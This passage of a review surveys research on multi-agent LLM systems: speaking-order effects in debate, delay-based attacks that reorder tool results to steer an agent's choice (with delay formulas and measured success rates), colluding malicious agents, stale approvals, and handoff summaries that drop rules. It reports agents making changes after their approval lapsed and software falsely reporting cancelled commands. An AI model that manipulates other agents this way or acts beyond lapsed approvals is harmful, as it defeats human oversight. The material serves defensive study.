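In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) found that debate rarely changed models' answers. Groups of two or three models discussed 50 political and social questions that have no correct answer. Each model answered before the discussion, and its final answer matched its first in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons. The study used newer models, including three versions of GPT-5.6. Instructions about tone strongly affected how much agreement the models expressed but rarely changed which option they chose.

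This result doesn't contradict the first-speaker advantage, because Qian didn't vary the speaking order and used a different measure. Qian's percentages include models that agreed from the start and had no reason to switch, while Xu and colleagues counted only contested questions. The models also committed to an answer before reading anyone else's. For the open-weight models whose probabilities Qian could read, the probability of an answer stayed near its maximum once the model had stated it, even after another model objected. In the debate about the shaft key, the strong agent stated the wrong answer in its first message and never changed it, and a researcher reading only the messages would have seen no change in the other two agents' positions either.

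Committing to an answer early might protect an agent from the others' influence, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the agents in Zhang and colleagues' study also answered alone first and the order of the list still changed their answers. The difference may come from the questions, since a reasoning problem gives a model more grounds to correct itself than an opinion question does, or from the smaller models.

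In a third experiment, reported in *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025) had a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral agent debate in all six possible orders. A separate model rated each agent's attitude in every round. The order had a significant effect on attitudes in the debates about abortion, climate change and gun violence. Early on, all three agents leaned further right when the Republican spoke first and further left when the Democrat did. By the closing statements, their attitudes tended to be the same whoever had started.

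These debates had ten rounds between the opening and closing statements, while the experiments of Xu and colleagues had four. But the number of rounds probably isn't the main reason for the difference. In a pilot test, Xu and colleagues found that agreement had largely levelled off by the fourth round, and once all three agents agree, no agent is left to reopen the question. The political agents had assigned identities that gave them a reason to keep disagreeing, and they didn't have to reach a decision. In a system that takes actions, an early effect can do harm even if it would have faded later, because the payer may transfer the money after the second message.

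### What the first speaker reveals

Speaking first can also be a disadvantage. *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that schedule meetings for people with private calendars. Five agents each managed a calendar with 16 slots, and groups of three had to agree on a slot for each new meeting. After each meeting, the researchers asked every agent how its beliefs about the others' calendars had changed. They counted only changes toward the truth, in units equivalent to one calendar slot, and reported the amount above a fixed allowance for necessary communication.

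First speakers had an average excess privacy loss of 4.71 slots, compared with 3.78 for agents that spoke later. The loss was higher for first speakers with all seven models, though the difference wasn't statistically clear for Llama 4 Maverick. Zou and colleagues suggest that the first speaker often has to propose slots or rule them out before it knows how much the others will reveal. First speakers got no measurable benefit from the extra privacy loss, since the disruption to their own calendars, compared with the best possible schedule, was about the same as for later speakers (1.84 and 1.86).

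The self-reports probably understate the leakage, since a separate model that read the messages found more. CalBench also assumes the agents report their calendars truthfully. An agent trying to collect private information would presumably do better to speak late, after the others had described their constraints, while one trying to steer the group toward a particular answer would have reason to speak early. A developer therefore can't make a suspect agent harmless by always giving it the same turn.

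### Human judges

People may also be sensitive to speaking order. This matters for the AI safety via debate proposal, in which two models argue for opposite answers and a person picks the winner. The person's choices are then used as training feedback. The proposal relies on true claims being easier to defend than false ones.

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to judge written debates about detective stories. In each six-turn debate, one model accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The judges were right 63% of the time when the model accusing the culprit spoke first, but only 41% of the time, which is worse than guessing, when it spoke second.

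The 22-point gap is larger than the main effect the researchers set out to measure. In most of the debates, they rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a known bias, for example by adding jargon or length, which moved judgments toward that side by 8.6 points on average.

But the evidence for the order effect is weaker than it looks. The study used only four stories and never swapped the speakers within a story. The model accusing the culprit spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so the judges may have done worse on the second pair because those stories were harder to solve. Some evidence against that explanation is that the judges favoured the first speaker in both pairs, by similar margins. They had only two suspects to choose from, so being right 41% of the time in the second pair means they chose the first speaker's suspect 59% of the time. With four stories, this could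 still be a coincidence. Running each debate in both orders would show whether speaking order caused the difference.

### When one of the agents is an attacker

None of these experiments moved a malicious agent between turns while keeping everything else fixed. The detective study comes closest, because one side often used manipulative arguments. Judges chose that side 67% of the time when it spoke first and 50% when it spoke second. However, the first speaker in each story always accused the same suspect, so this comparison has the same weakness as the previous one.

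The claim that an attacker gains by speaking first is therefore an inference, though the experiments with honest agents make it plausible. In the tests of Xu and colleagues, an agent that resisted changing its answer gained influence, and a malicious agent has no reason to change its answer. It could also write more persuasively than an honest agent, a possibility that researchers have studied in tests of persuasive insiders. But the other agents might reject its answer because it looks odd, which is less likely with an honest mistake.

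The best evidence with real attackers comes from simultaneous debates. In *MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), five agents answered alone before reading each other's answers, and a coordinator produced the final result. When three of the five agents colluded on a wrong answer, the system got wrong 28.30% of the tasks it had answered correctly without an attack. Only 3.26% of the honest agents that began with the right answer switched to a wrong one. Most of the harm therefore seems to have happened in the final step, where the coordinator read three wrong answers and two from honest agents.

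The low rate of switching suggests that answering alone first protects honest agents, but doesn't prove it, because the models, tasks and wrong answers all differed from those in the sequential experiments. To measure the protection, researchers would have to run the same team on the same questions with both simultaneous and sequential turns, placing the same attacker in each position.

### Simultaneous and random turns

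Even without that test, there is a good case for having agents answer alone before a discussion. In the debate about the shaft key, this would have put the right answer in front of all three agents. It would also let the developer compare the first answers with the final one and see whether an objection was lost. The main disadvantage, apart from the wait for the slowest agent, is that agents can't build on each other's work in their first answers. Even when agents answer simultaneously, the order in which their answers are listed still has an effect.

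A random speaking order would prevent an attacker from planning for a particular turn. In a team of three, a compromised agent would speak first in only a third of the debates. This works only if the software chooses the order and the agents can't influence it. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between a fixed order and a random one, which makes sense because a fixed order chosen without regard to the answers is one of the possible random orders.

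If the developer knows which agent is the most reliable, randomising the speaking order slightly lowers accuracy. Based on averages from Xu and colleagues, accuracy would be about 67.6% if the strong agent spoke first or last at random, compared with 68.78% if it always spoke first. But with a fixed order, an attacker can tell which agent is most worth compromising. For decisions that are hard to reverse, losing about one percentage point of accuracy to avoid this seems acceptable.

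Zhang and colleagues proposed a third method, which sorts the answers by how many other agents agree with them and puts the most popular one last. It improved the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B on logic puzzles by 8.8 points and that of GPT-4o-mini by 2. If three of five agents were attackers colluding on one wrong answer, that answer would be the most popular, so the method would put it last, where it would have the most influence.

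Choosing a speaking order is easier in the invoice system than in a debate among equals, because the agents have different jobs. The checker should write its note before it sees any proposal from the payer, and the payer should not be able to transfer money until that note arrives.

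## Experiments on late and reordered delivery

Even when agents speak in a fixed order, their messages may be read in a different one. If the payer in the invoice system asks the checker, the bank's software and a supplier database for information at the same time, the answers may arrive in any order. Someone who can slow down one of these sources can change that order without writing any messages.

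### Steering a decision with delays alone

In *ChronosAttack*, Moafi and Vashagh (2026) tested whether such an attacker could control a decision. Their agent has to choose one of three options and calls several tools at once. The runtime, the software that runs the tools, passes each result to the model as soon as it arrives. The attacker can delay any result, up to a limit D at which the runtime gives up on the call. They can't change, add, remove, duplicate or speed up a result, and they don't need access to the model or its prompt. Controlling a slow data source, or the queue that the runtime uses for finished calls, might be enough. Checksums and signatures still match because the results themselves are unchanged.

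The delays can be short. Suppose four results are due after 50, 100, 150 and 200 milliseconds, and the attacker wants the first to arrive last. The other three need no delay. The first has to arrive after the one due at 200 ms, and a gap of 1 ms is enough to separate them, so it must arrive at 201 ms. The attacker therefore holds it for 201 − 50 = 151 ms. For any other order, the attacker goes through the results in the order they want and delays each one until just after the one before it:

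delay = max(0, arrival of the previous result + 1 ms − time when this result is due)

Reversing all four results takes delays of 0, 51, 102 and 153 ms.

Moafi and Vashagh use two measures, because a decision can depend on order in ways that don't help an attacker. For example, an agent might switch between two options that the attacker doesn't want. They measure order sensitivity as the mutual information between the order Π, drawn at random from all possible orders, and the decision Y:

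I(Π; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | Π)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the decision, in bits, and H(Y | Π) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the order. The result is 0 if the order has no effect on the decision, and with three options it can't exceed log₂ 3, or about 1.58. To measure steering, they choose a target option in advance and compare how often the agent picks it:

Δ = target rate in the attacker's order − target rate in the natural order

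The experiments covered six models and six invented tasks, with 30 trials per order, though no model did all six tasks in the same study. In one task, the agent chose among three tree-planting programmes after reading reports on equity, heat reduction, tree survival and cost. It read one report per turn and wrote a provisional choice after each. The prompt included an instruction not to treat arrival order as a sign of importance. The attacker fixed an order before seeing any decisions and used it on every model. In the tasks with four reports, this order moved the report that favoured the target from first to last.

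The four newer tasks gave these target rates, in the natural order and then in the attacker's order:

| Task | GPT-5.6 Terra | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Qwen3-235B | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software release | 57% → 93% | 93% → 90% | 0% → 100% | 20% → 90% |
| Microgrid | 80% → 90% | 10% → 30% | 0% → 70% | 13% → 67% |
| Tree planting | 3% → 3% | 47% → 93% | 0% → 100% | 93% → 77% |
| Water supply | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 0% → 100% | 100% → 100% |

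Qwen3 went from never choosing the target to always choosing it in three of the four tasks. The other models' choices changed less, and sometimes not at all. In the water supply task, they already chose the target every time, so the attack could not increase the rate. In one of the two older tasks, the attacker's order reduced how often Gemini chose the target from 100% to 7%.

One message order may affect a model even if another doesn't. For tree planting, Moafi and Vashagh tested all 24 orders ten times on each model and picked the one that worked best for each. In new trials, the chosen order raised Terra's target rate from 0% to 60%, although the fixed order had had no effect on it. The rate rose from 37% to 100% for Gemini and from 0% to 97% for Qwen3. For Claude, the search found nothing better than the natural order. An attacker would need to observe 240 decisions per model to copy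 this search, but half as many trials were enough to find a strong order for Qwen3 and Gemini.

All four models were sensitive to order in this task. The mutual information between report order and choice was 0.90 bits for Qwen3, 0.49 for Gemini, 0.40 for Claude and 0.15 for Terra. Ten trials per order produce some apparent dependence by chance, and subtracting it leaves 0.80, 0.40, 0.32 and 0.07 bits, respectively. The position of the equity report decided Qwen3's choice, while Gemini and Claude responded mostly to the positions of the heat and cost reports. Looking only for large changes in order would not help, because the fixed attack swapped three pairs of reports and moved Qwen3 to 100%, but another order that also swapped three pairs left it at 0%.

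### Why taking control from the attacker isn't enough

Moafi and Vashagh compared four defences, none of which lets the attacker choose the order that the model reads:

- A barrier waits for all the results and shows them together in a fixed order.
- Random ordering shuffles the results afresh for every decision.
- An order vote asks the model for a decision in each of the 24 orders and accepts an option only if it gets at least 16 votes.
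- Order-invariant synthesis has the model summarise each result in a separate call, without seeing the others, and then decide from the summaries in a fixed order.

The first three defences (the barrier, random ordering and the vote) each still led at least one model to the attacker's target more often than the natural order did. With the barrier, Gemini chose the target in 60% of trials, compared with 37% without a defence or an attack. The barrier kept the natural order but showed all the reports in one prompt, so the agent no longer made provisional choices before its final one. Random ordering raised Qwen3's target rate from 0% to 40%, because about half of the 24 orders lead Qwen3 to the target. The vote chose the target for Qwen3 in 70% of decisions and abstained in the rest, because a vote finds the option that most orders favour, which for Qwen3 was different from the one the natural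 order favoured.

Synthesis did best, keeping every model except Terra at or below its natural target rate. Terra's rate was 3% instead of 0%. Synthesis used five or six model calls per decision, about as many as the undefended agent, while the vote used 24. But it also moved Gemini away from its natural behaviour. Under the fixed attack, it reduced Gemini's target rate from 90% to 0%, below the natural rate of 37% to 47%. Even without an attack, it shifted 30% of the probability in Gemini's decisions from some options to others, which would have helped an attacker who wanted one of the options that became more likely.

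How much this matters depends on why a developer would want the natural decision back. The natural order only reflects which tools are fastest, and none of the options is correct. A developer who has tested an agent in that order has a reason to preserve its behaviour, but there is no earlier behaviour to restore if the agent was built and tested with a barrier from the start. The barrier is also the simplest of the four, though it makes every decision wait for the slowest result, so an attacker can still cause a delay.

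These results show that order can control a decision, but not that an attacker could do this to a working system. Moafi and Vashagh replayed tool results in a chosen order instead of delaying live tools, and they didn't measure how long a delay real runtimes tolerate. Their invented tasks also had balanced options, which probably made decisions easier to change than in a task with a clear answer. Finally, the experiment involved only one agent, which read tool results. It presented these results as user messages, as some frameworks do with messages from other agents, so a similar effect between agents is likely. But unlike tool results, agents can refer to each other's messages and argue.

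### Early results change what an agent looks for

In ChronosAttack, the agent eventually reads the same evidence in every order, but an agent that can search for more information may end up with different evidence depending on the order. In *The Scheduler Is a Hidden Retriever*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions that required facts from several documents. They supplied six documents, held back one that the agent needed, and allowed one search to find it. Some agents had to decide whether to search, and for what, after only two documents had arrived, while others decided after all six.

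For one question, the agent had to compare when two film directors had died. In one run, a page naming one of the directors arrived early, and the agent searched for his biography and found the date of his death. In another run, the page arrived late, so the agent used its only search to find out who he was and ended up with his name but not the date.

Ren and colleagues call an agent "schedule invariant" for an outcome if changing the delivery order doesn't change that outcome's probabilities when the question, evidence, search tool and model settings are fixed. They ran each question twice in each of eight orders, then subtracted the disagreement between repeats of the same order from the disagreement between different orders. Agents that decided after two documents were clearly not schedule invariant. Across eight combinations of model and task, the sets of documents they found differed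 by 11.6 to 23.8 percentage points more between orders than between repeats. This difference was small for agents that waited for all six documents.

Sorting the first two documents before showing them made almost no difference. On one task, the extra disagreement was 21.7 points with sorting and 21.6 without. The agent's search depended on which documents had arrived, which sorting doesn't change. Even when the remaining documents arrived after an early search, the agents' next proposed searches still differed by 5.5 to 14.7 points more than repeats did. A barrier therefore has to come before the first decision that affects later ones, which may be a search rather than the final answer.

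Measuring only accuracy can miss this problem. When agents could search only once, waiting raised DeepSeek V4's accuracy by 30.3 points on one type of question, but by only 3.6 on another and not at all on a third. When Ren and colleagues allowed GPT-5.6 a second search, the agents that started early were slightly more accurate than those that waited (43.6% versus 40.9%), but the evidence they collected still depended more on the order of delivery. This would make it harder for an auditor to reproduce how such an agent reached its answer. None of these tests included an attacker, but an attacker who could delay documents could presumably choose which ones the agent read before its first search.

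An agent that always searches after two documents can become schedule invariant only by ignoring useful information. Suppose two sets of documents contain the same two uninformative pages, but each set calls for a search for a different missing document. If the uninformative pages arrive first, the agent must behave the same way in both cases. Schedule invariance then requires the same behaviour even when more informative pages arrive first. If a search can find only one of the two missing documents, the agent therefore fails at least half the time on average. With k such sets and a search that can find at most b of the k missing documents, the average failure rate is at least 1 − b/k.

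The proposed remedy, Confluent Evidence Acquisition, splits a question into subquestions and starts work on each one when all its documents have arrived, instead of relying on a document count. If two subquestions need the only search, a priority fixed in advance decides which gets it. In such cases, giving the search to whichever subquestion requested it first added 21.6 points of disagreement. With both rules, disagreement between orders stayed within about 1 point of the disagreement between repeats. Accuracy was 12.6 points higher than with early searching on one benchmark, 3.6 points higher on another and unchanged on the third.

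Waiting for everything would give most of the same benefit. GPT-5.6's average response time was 26.5 seconds with the remedy, compared with 27.3 seconds when the same program waited behind a barrier. But the remedy produced the first partial answers 8.7 seconds earlier, which could help a system that can safely use them on their own.

### Reports that arrive while an agent is working

*Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tested messages between agents on tasks that an agent could get right or wrong. A main agent divided each task among subagents and kept working while they ran. It received their reports either in one batch after they had all finished or asynchronously, one at a time. Nine systems attempted 200 tasks three times in each mode.

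Mean task success was 29.7% with batched delivery and 26.0% with asynchronous delivery. The table also gives scores for two kinds of awkward report in the asynchronous runs. Each score ranges from 0 to 100, with half based on how the agent responded and half on the result.

| System | Success, batched | Success, asynchronous | Score on outdated reports | Score on duplicate reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
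| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42.3% | 38.2% | 53.4 | 15.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 41.3% | 38.8% | 43.9 | 18.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 40.2% | 34.3% | 47.8 | 4.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 35.7% | 34.7% | 47.6 | 2.7 |
| GLM5.3 Flash | 25.5% | 20.8% | 47.8 | 11.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.2% | 19.2% | 30.0 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 21.3% | 18.7% | 45.5 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 19.7% | 17.0% | 32.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash High | 18.3% | 12.3% | 13.8 | 2.7 |

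The differences for individual systems are small, and some could be chance, but all nine systems did worse with asynchronous delivery. If each system were equally likely to do better in either mode, this would happen only once in 512 times. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that because the systems attempted the same tasks, so their results are not independent.

Some recorded runs show how timing can cause harm. In a scheduling task, the main agent gave its final answer while another agent still had half of the required plans. The shutdown that followed cancelled that agent before it could deliver them. In a data recovery task, two agents opened the damaged database before any report arrived, then made up records from assumptions instead of decoding the log.

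Duplicate reports produced the lowest average score, 8.6. An agent that receives the same completion message twice should do nothing the second time. The score was also low partly because a run counted as zero if the main agent finished before the report arrived. Telling three of the systems to rebuild their remaining plan after every report raised their overall scores by only 2.6 to 3.5 points and used 7.5% to 10.2% more model calls.

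Zeng and colleagues used a controller that held each report until the task reached a chosen stage, so the reports came at more awkward moments than they might in ordinary use. The subagents also ran separately in the two modes, and their reports differed. The experiment therefore compares two ways of running a team and, unlike the replayed experiments, doesn't isolate the effect of delivery.

### Approvals that no longer hold

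A correct report can also become outdated before another agent uses it. In one *Async-RBench* task, a subagent reports that a program has passed its tests, and another subagent then changes the code. The report no longer applies to the current program, but nothing in it indicates this.

How often agents act on outdated information depends heavily on how they divide the work. Khan, whose trip-booking example appeared earlier, tested three arrangements of GPT-4o agents with shared memory. Agents acted on outdated information in 1% of sessions when a planner finished before an executor started, and in 100% when an editor and a reviewer both read a document before either changed it. Khan designed those two arrangements to be extremes. In the third, where agents reported, prioritised and fixed a fault, the rate was 35%.

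Checking for changes whenever an agent wrote to the shared memory reduced that rate to 3% in a comparison run. In the remaining cases, the reporting agent wrote its ticket twice. The agent that set priorities read the first version and sent its judgement in a message without writing to the memory, so nothing triggered the check. A check that covers only the shared memory can miss outdated information in messages between agents.

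*Position* (2026) argues that many failures that look like poor communication between agents are conflicts of this kind. It links "inter-agent misalignment", which made up 36.9% of the failures in an earlier collection, to outdated reads and inconsistent data. This is plausible, but matching categories doesn't show how many of those failures had these causes.

Security researchers call the gap between a check and the action that relies on it "time of check to time of use". Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for such gaps in 66 office, banking and travel tasks. In 56, a later step relied on something an earlier step had read, which could have changed in the meantime. They labelled the tasks by hand from the expected sequence of steps, so these are potential vulnerabilities, not successful attacks. In the tasks on a messaging platform, the gap averaged 1.7 seconds. Merging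 the two steps into one tool reduced it to 0.07 seconds, because the model no longer had to interpret the first result before making the next call. An automatic monitor that relied on tool descriptions detected only 25% of the gaps in the expected sequences and 14% in the plans that agents actually made.

The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) found only one other study devoted to this problem. That study found the same gap in ten open-source browser agents, because a web page can change after an agent plans its next click.

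The most detailed measurements concern approvals. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories for agent products in which an approval didn't cover the action that followed. In 12 of them, nothing changed after the approval, and the product did more than the approval allowed. In the other five, the product still accepted the approval after a change that should have ended it. For example, a user approved a script, somebody rewrote it, and the agent ran the new version. Thirteen of the advisories concern a single product, so the collection doesn't show how common the problem is.

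Santos-Grueiro then gave five models tasks in which the approval, or a fact it depended on, changed after the agent had begun to act. The agents had instructions in their prompt to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Some agents got no signal that the approval or fact had changed, some got a notice, and some had a tool for checking the current status. The table shows how many runs ended with an unauthorised change.

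| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Fable's totals are smaller because its provider's safety filter blocked the other runs. Without a signal, the agents often could not detect the change. But in 14 of the 36 cases their ordinary tools would have revealed it, and GPT made an unauthorised change in 8 of those and Sonnet in 9. The three stronger models almost always followed a notice that reached them in time. A status tool helped only the models that used it, and GPT used it after the change in 34 of 36 runs and Sonnet in 12.

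A notice that arrives late doesn't help, and neither does a last-minute check if the approval changes just after it. Santos-Grueiro tested the second case with separate services for approvals and for the records the agents edited. When the approval ended between the final check and the edit, the edit went through in all 15 runs. Checking more often shortens the time between the final check and the edit, but the approval can still end during that time.

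To close the gap, the service that makes the change has to check the approval in the same indivisible step as the write. If another service holds the approval, Santos-Grueiro's design has that service issue a reservation that names the exact action, works once and soon expires. The service making the change then uses up the reservation as it writes. In the tests, this design refused every unauthorised change and added less than a millisecond, on average, to a process that took about 50 milliseconds. The reservation stays valid until it expires, even if someone withdraws the approval behind it, so a short lifetime is safer. When sixteen agents tried to change the same record at once, one succeeded and the other fifteen had to start again because the first change had made their reservations outdated.

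An agent can invalidate an approval it has already received. In tests with LangChain, a widely used framework, all five models requested two changes to the same ticket at once and got approval for both. Each approval covered only the ticket version current at the time, so the first change invalidated the second approval by creating a new version. LangChain still made the second change without asking the model or the approver again.

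### Actions that finish before the check

In the cases so far, the check came before the action and went out of date. Some systems instead start the check and the agent at the same time to reduce delay. According to OpenAI's documentation for its Agents SDK, a framework for building agents, checks on an agent's input run in parallel with the agent by default. By the time an input fails the check, the agent may already have used its tools. An unsafe action gets through whenever the model's thinking time plus the tool's running time is shorter than the check. For example, a check that takes three seconds can't stop a transfer that the agent decides on in two seconds and completes in half a second. An attacker could make this more likely by slowing down the check.

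Developers can change this setting so that the agent waits. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends waiting when starting the agent would be too costly or risky. It also recommends human approval before actions such as cancellations and edits, and warns that input checks apply only to the first agent in a chain. In the invoice system, an input check would cover the request to the coordinator but not the checker's note to the payer. A check attached to the payment tool would run no matter which agent requested the payment.

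Pausing one action for human approval may not stop related actions. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested the pause, cancel and time-out functions of six agent frameworks, five of which can ask a person for approval before an action. In all five, if an agent requests two actions in one step and only one needs approval, the framework pauses that action but carries out the other. Suppose the payer asks to transfer money, which needs approval, and to email the supplier that the payment is on its way, which doesn't. The supplier can receive the email while the finance director is still deciding, even if the director then refuses the transfer.

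With live models, actions went ahead during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs, including every run in which a model requested the actions together. On more ordinary customer service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time and the weakness didn't appear. Relying on this pattern would be risky, because Khan found that injected text could make an agent combine the actions. To fix the weakness, Khan built a separate program that holds every action until the decision arrives. It blocked all the violations found in the tests and added about a millisecond per change, but it works only if no action can bypass it.

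Software can also report a cancellation that hasn't happened. In tests described in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a user interrupted an agent during a 30-second command. The software immediately reported that it had aborted the command, but the command ran to the end in all three trials. *Airlock* (2026) compares the rules of two protocols, A2A and MCP, and finds that neither guarantees cancellation. Under A2A, an agent tries to cancel but doesn't guarantee success, and under MCP, the receiver may ignore the request. A finance director who tells an agent to cancel a transfer should therefore ask the bank whether the money has left the account, since the agent's report may be wrong.

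## Experiments on shortened messages and handoffs

A message can reach the right agent on time and in order but still lack information the agent needs. This can happen at any handoff, because an agent that has only a summary can't tell what the summary leaves out.

### One handoff worked by hand

Suppose the checker in the invoice system writes this 62-word note:

> The invoice for 4,200 matches the contract and is due on Friday. The supplier changed its bank details by email on Monday. Do not pay until Priya in finance has confirmed the new details by phone. If she has not done so by Friday, leave the invoice unpaid and tell her. The supplier is short of cash, but that information is for finance only.

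The framework allows 25 words per handoff, so a model shortens the note:

> The 4,200 invoice matches the contract and is due Friday. The supplier is short of cash and changed its bank details on Monday, and confirmation is pending.

The short version contains only true statements and still mentions the new bank details, but it omits most of what the payer needs to act safely.

| Original note | Short version | What the payer can no longer know |
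|---|---|---|
| Do not pay until Priya has confirmed | "confirmation is pending" | Whether it must wait or may pay in the meantime |
| Priya confirms by phone | Nothing | Who has to confirm, and that another email from the supplier isn't enough |
| If Friday comes first, leave the invoice unpaid and tell Priya | "due Friday" | That paying late is acceptable |
| The cash shortage is for finance only | "short of cash" | That it must not repeat this outside finance |

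The word limit didn't force these losses. This version has 24 words:

> Do not pay the supplier's 4,200 invoice until Priya confirms the new bank details by phone; otherwise hold it and tell her. Due Friday.

This summary leaves out the cash shortage, which the payer doesn't need, and keeps everything the payer has to obey. The safety of a short handoff therefore depends on which kind of summary models tend to write.

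### Facts outlast the rules about them

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Without Rules*, tested this with 36 short scenarios from fields such as scheduling, human resources and medical administration. None involved an attacker. Each scenario contained ordinary facts that the next agent needed, a private fact it didn't need, and rules about what it could pass on. In one, a person has an appointment with an immigration lawyer, and the coordinator should learn only that the person is unavailable.

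Models wrote handoffs in five formats, from free text to JSON (a text format with named fields), then wrote them again under caps of 40 and 25 words. A judge model scored each rule and each ordinary fact 1 if it was intact in the handoff, 0.75 if paraphrased, 0.35 if weakened and 0 if missing.

| Model | Rules, no hard cap | Rules, 40 words | Rules, 25 words | Ordinary facts, 25 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
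| GPT-5-mini | 0.954 | 0.919 | 0.690 | 0.997 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.880 | 0.774 | 0.580 | 0.972 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.915 | 0.711 | 0.557 | 0.977 |

Under the 25-word cap, between 25% and 39% of the rules disappeared entirely, while the ordinary facts almost always survived intact. Some kinds of rule did much worse than others. In GPT-5-mini's handoffs, outright bans on disclosure scored 0.87, but hedges such as "not confirmed" scored 0.48 and statements such as "Alex told me this privately" scored 0.29. A shortened message can therefore present a guess as a fact and omit where it came from.

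The original transcripts averaged only 29 words. With GPT-5-mini, the handoffs had 8% fewer tokens than the transcripts under the 40-word cap and 45% fewer under the 25-word cap. With DeepSeek, they had 38% and 64% fewer. Working systems often compress much more. On 493 records from another benchmark, the score for rules fell to 0.28 under compression, which suggests the short scenarios understate the problem.

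These scores cover ordinary facts, so they don't measure how often a handoff kept a private fact but dropped its rule. To test that case, Wang and colleagues wrote handoffs that all contained the private fact and changed only the wording of the rule. The table shows how many of 48 replies revealed the fact, including in paraphrase.

| Rule in the handoff | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-R1-32B | Qwen3-32B |
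|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 47 | 48 |
| "Use discretion" | 44 | 36 | 31 |
| "Please consider not disclosing" the fact | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| The fact "is confidential" | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| "Do not disclose" the fact | 2 | 1 | 2 |

A vague rule had little more effect than no rule. Agents also rarely restored a missing rule. Of the 40 handoffs that models wrote without any cue about privacy, only 3 included an added caution.

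The test that comes closest to measuring a leak rate for a whole system had models write the handoffs themselves, using prompts meant to protect the private fact. The fact still appeared, word for word or under a known alias, in 58 of 288 final replies from GPT-5-mini (20%) and 42 of 288 from DeepSeek (15%).

Passing on the full text doesn't reliably prevent leaks, and a short note that tells the agent exactly what to withhold can be safer. Single agents that read the whole transcript, including its rules, leaked the fact in 20 of 48 replies with GPT-5-mini and 11 of 48 with DeepSeek. With a handoff that stated the rule explicitly, the counts were 2 and 1.

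### Blockers that stop blocking

In the invoice example, the most dangerous detail to lose is the instruction not to pay. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied this kind of instruction, called a blocker, which forbids an action until somebody meets a condition. They describe a blocker with four fields: the order to stop, the unmet condition, the person who can resolve it, and what the agent may do in the meantime.

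A handoff preserves a blocker if it still makes the action depend on the condition. In most of the tests, a blocker counted as preserved only if the handoff marked it as active, included its condition and a safe alternative, and didn't reduce it to a caveat or something to check later. Mentioning the missing approval wasn't enough. By this definition, the first 25-word note about the invoice fails and the 24-word one passes.

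The main experiment had 1,296 runs across six model configurations. In every run, a reviewer had already identified the blocker correctly. A separate model call wrote the handoff, and another agent then chose an action without seeing the underlying policy. The researchers weakened blockers in five ways, and the table shows the most damaging variant of each.

| Change to the handoff | What happens to the blocker | Blocker weakened or lost | Forbidden action chosen |
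|---|---|---|---|
| Compression over several stages | Fields drop out, or a stop becomes a caveat | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Plan assimilation | The stop becomes a small change to work already under way | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Convergence | Repeated assurances of low risk absorb the objection | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Ownership deferral | A named person's duty becomes an optional check for someone later | 76.7% | 60.8% |
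| Precedent substitution | An earlier approval replaces the missing one | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| None (control) | The handoff carries the original blocker directly | 0% | 0% |

Every blocker was intact in the 336 control runs because the researchers supplied it in full. No agent in these runs chose the forbidden action, so the agents could follow a blocker when they received one.

The other rates come from experiments in which the researchers prompted each kind of weakening and told the acting agent that caveats don't block an action. These rates therefore measure how much harm such wording does, not how often agents would write it on their own.

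Agents can also act safely after receiving a damaged handoff. In a separate test of compression with 48 runs per method, light summaries weakened 25% of blockers but led to no forbidden actions. Ordinary handoffs weakened all blockers, and agents chose the forbidden action in 54.2% of runs. Counting only forbidden actions would miss the damage in the light summaries, which could affect another agent that later relies on the same text.

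Sun and colleagues then took 64 handoffs, most of them damaged, and gave each to two acting agents. The agents chose the forbidden action 85.2% of the time. Restoring all four fields reduced this to zero and raised the share of agents that recognised the blocker from 6.2% to 99.2%. When the repair left out the order to stop, the rate of forbidden actions was 7.0%, but it stayed at zero when any one of the other fields was left out. In a related test, adding only the order to stop reduced forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero, while adding only the unmet condition left them at 73.4%. If a handoff has room for only one part of a blocker, it should include the order to stop, such as "do not pay", rather than the other fields.

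Telling the acting agent to check for authorisation also reduced forbidden actions, from 85.2% to 1.6%, without any change to the handoffs. This protects the agent that gets the instruction, but if that agent passes the same handoff to another, the second agent still receives a damaged blocker.

### Summaries of summaries

Losses can build up when each agent summarises the previous agent's summary. In a three-stage test by Wang and colleagues, the rule score fell by a further 0.38 points with GPT-5-mini and 0.28 with DeepSeek by the third stage when agents recalled only part of the previous handoff. There was no clear decline when agents received the whole previous handoff. Leaks didn't rise steadily, because later summaries sometimes dropped the private fact along with its rule.

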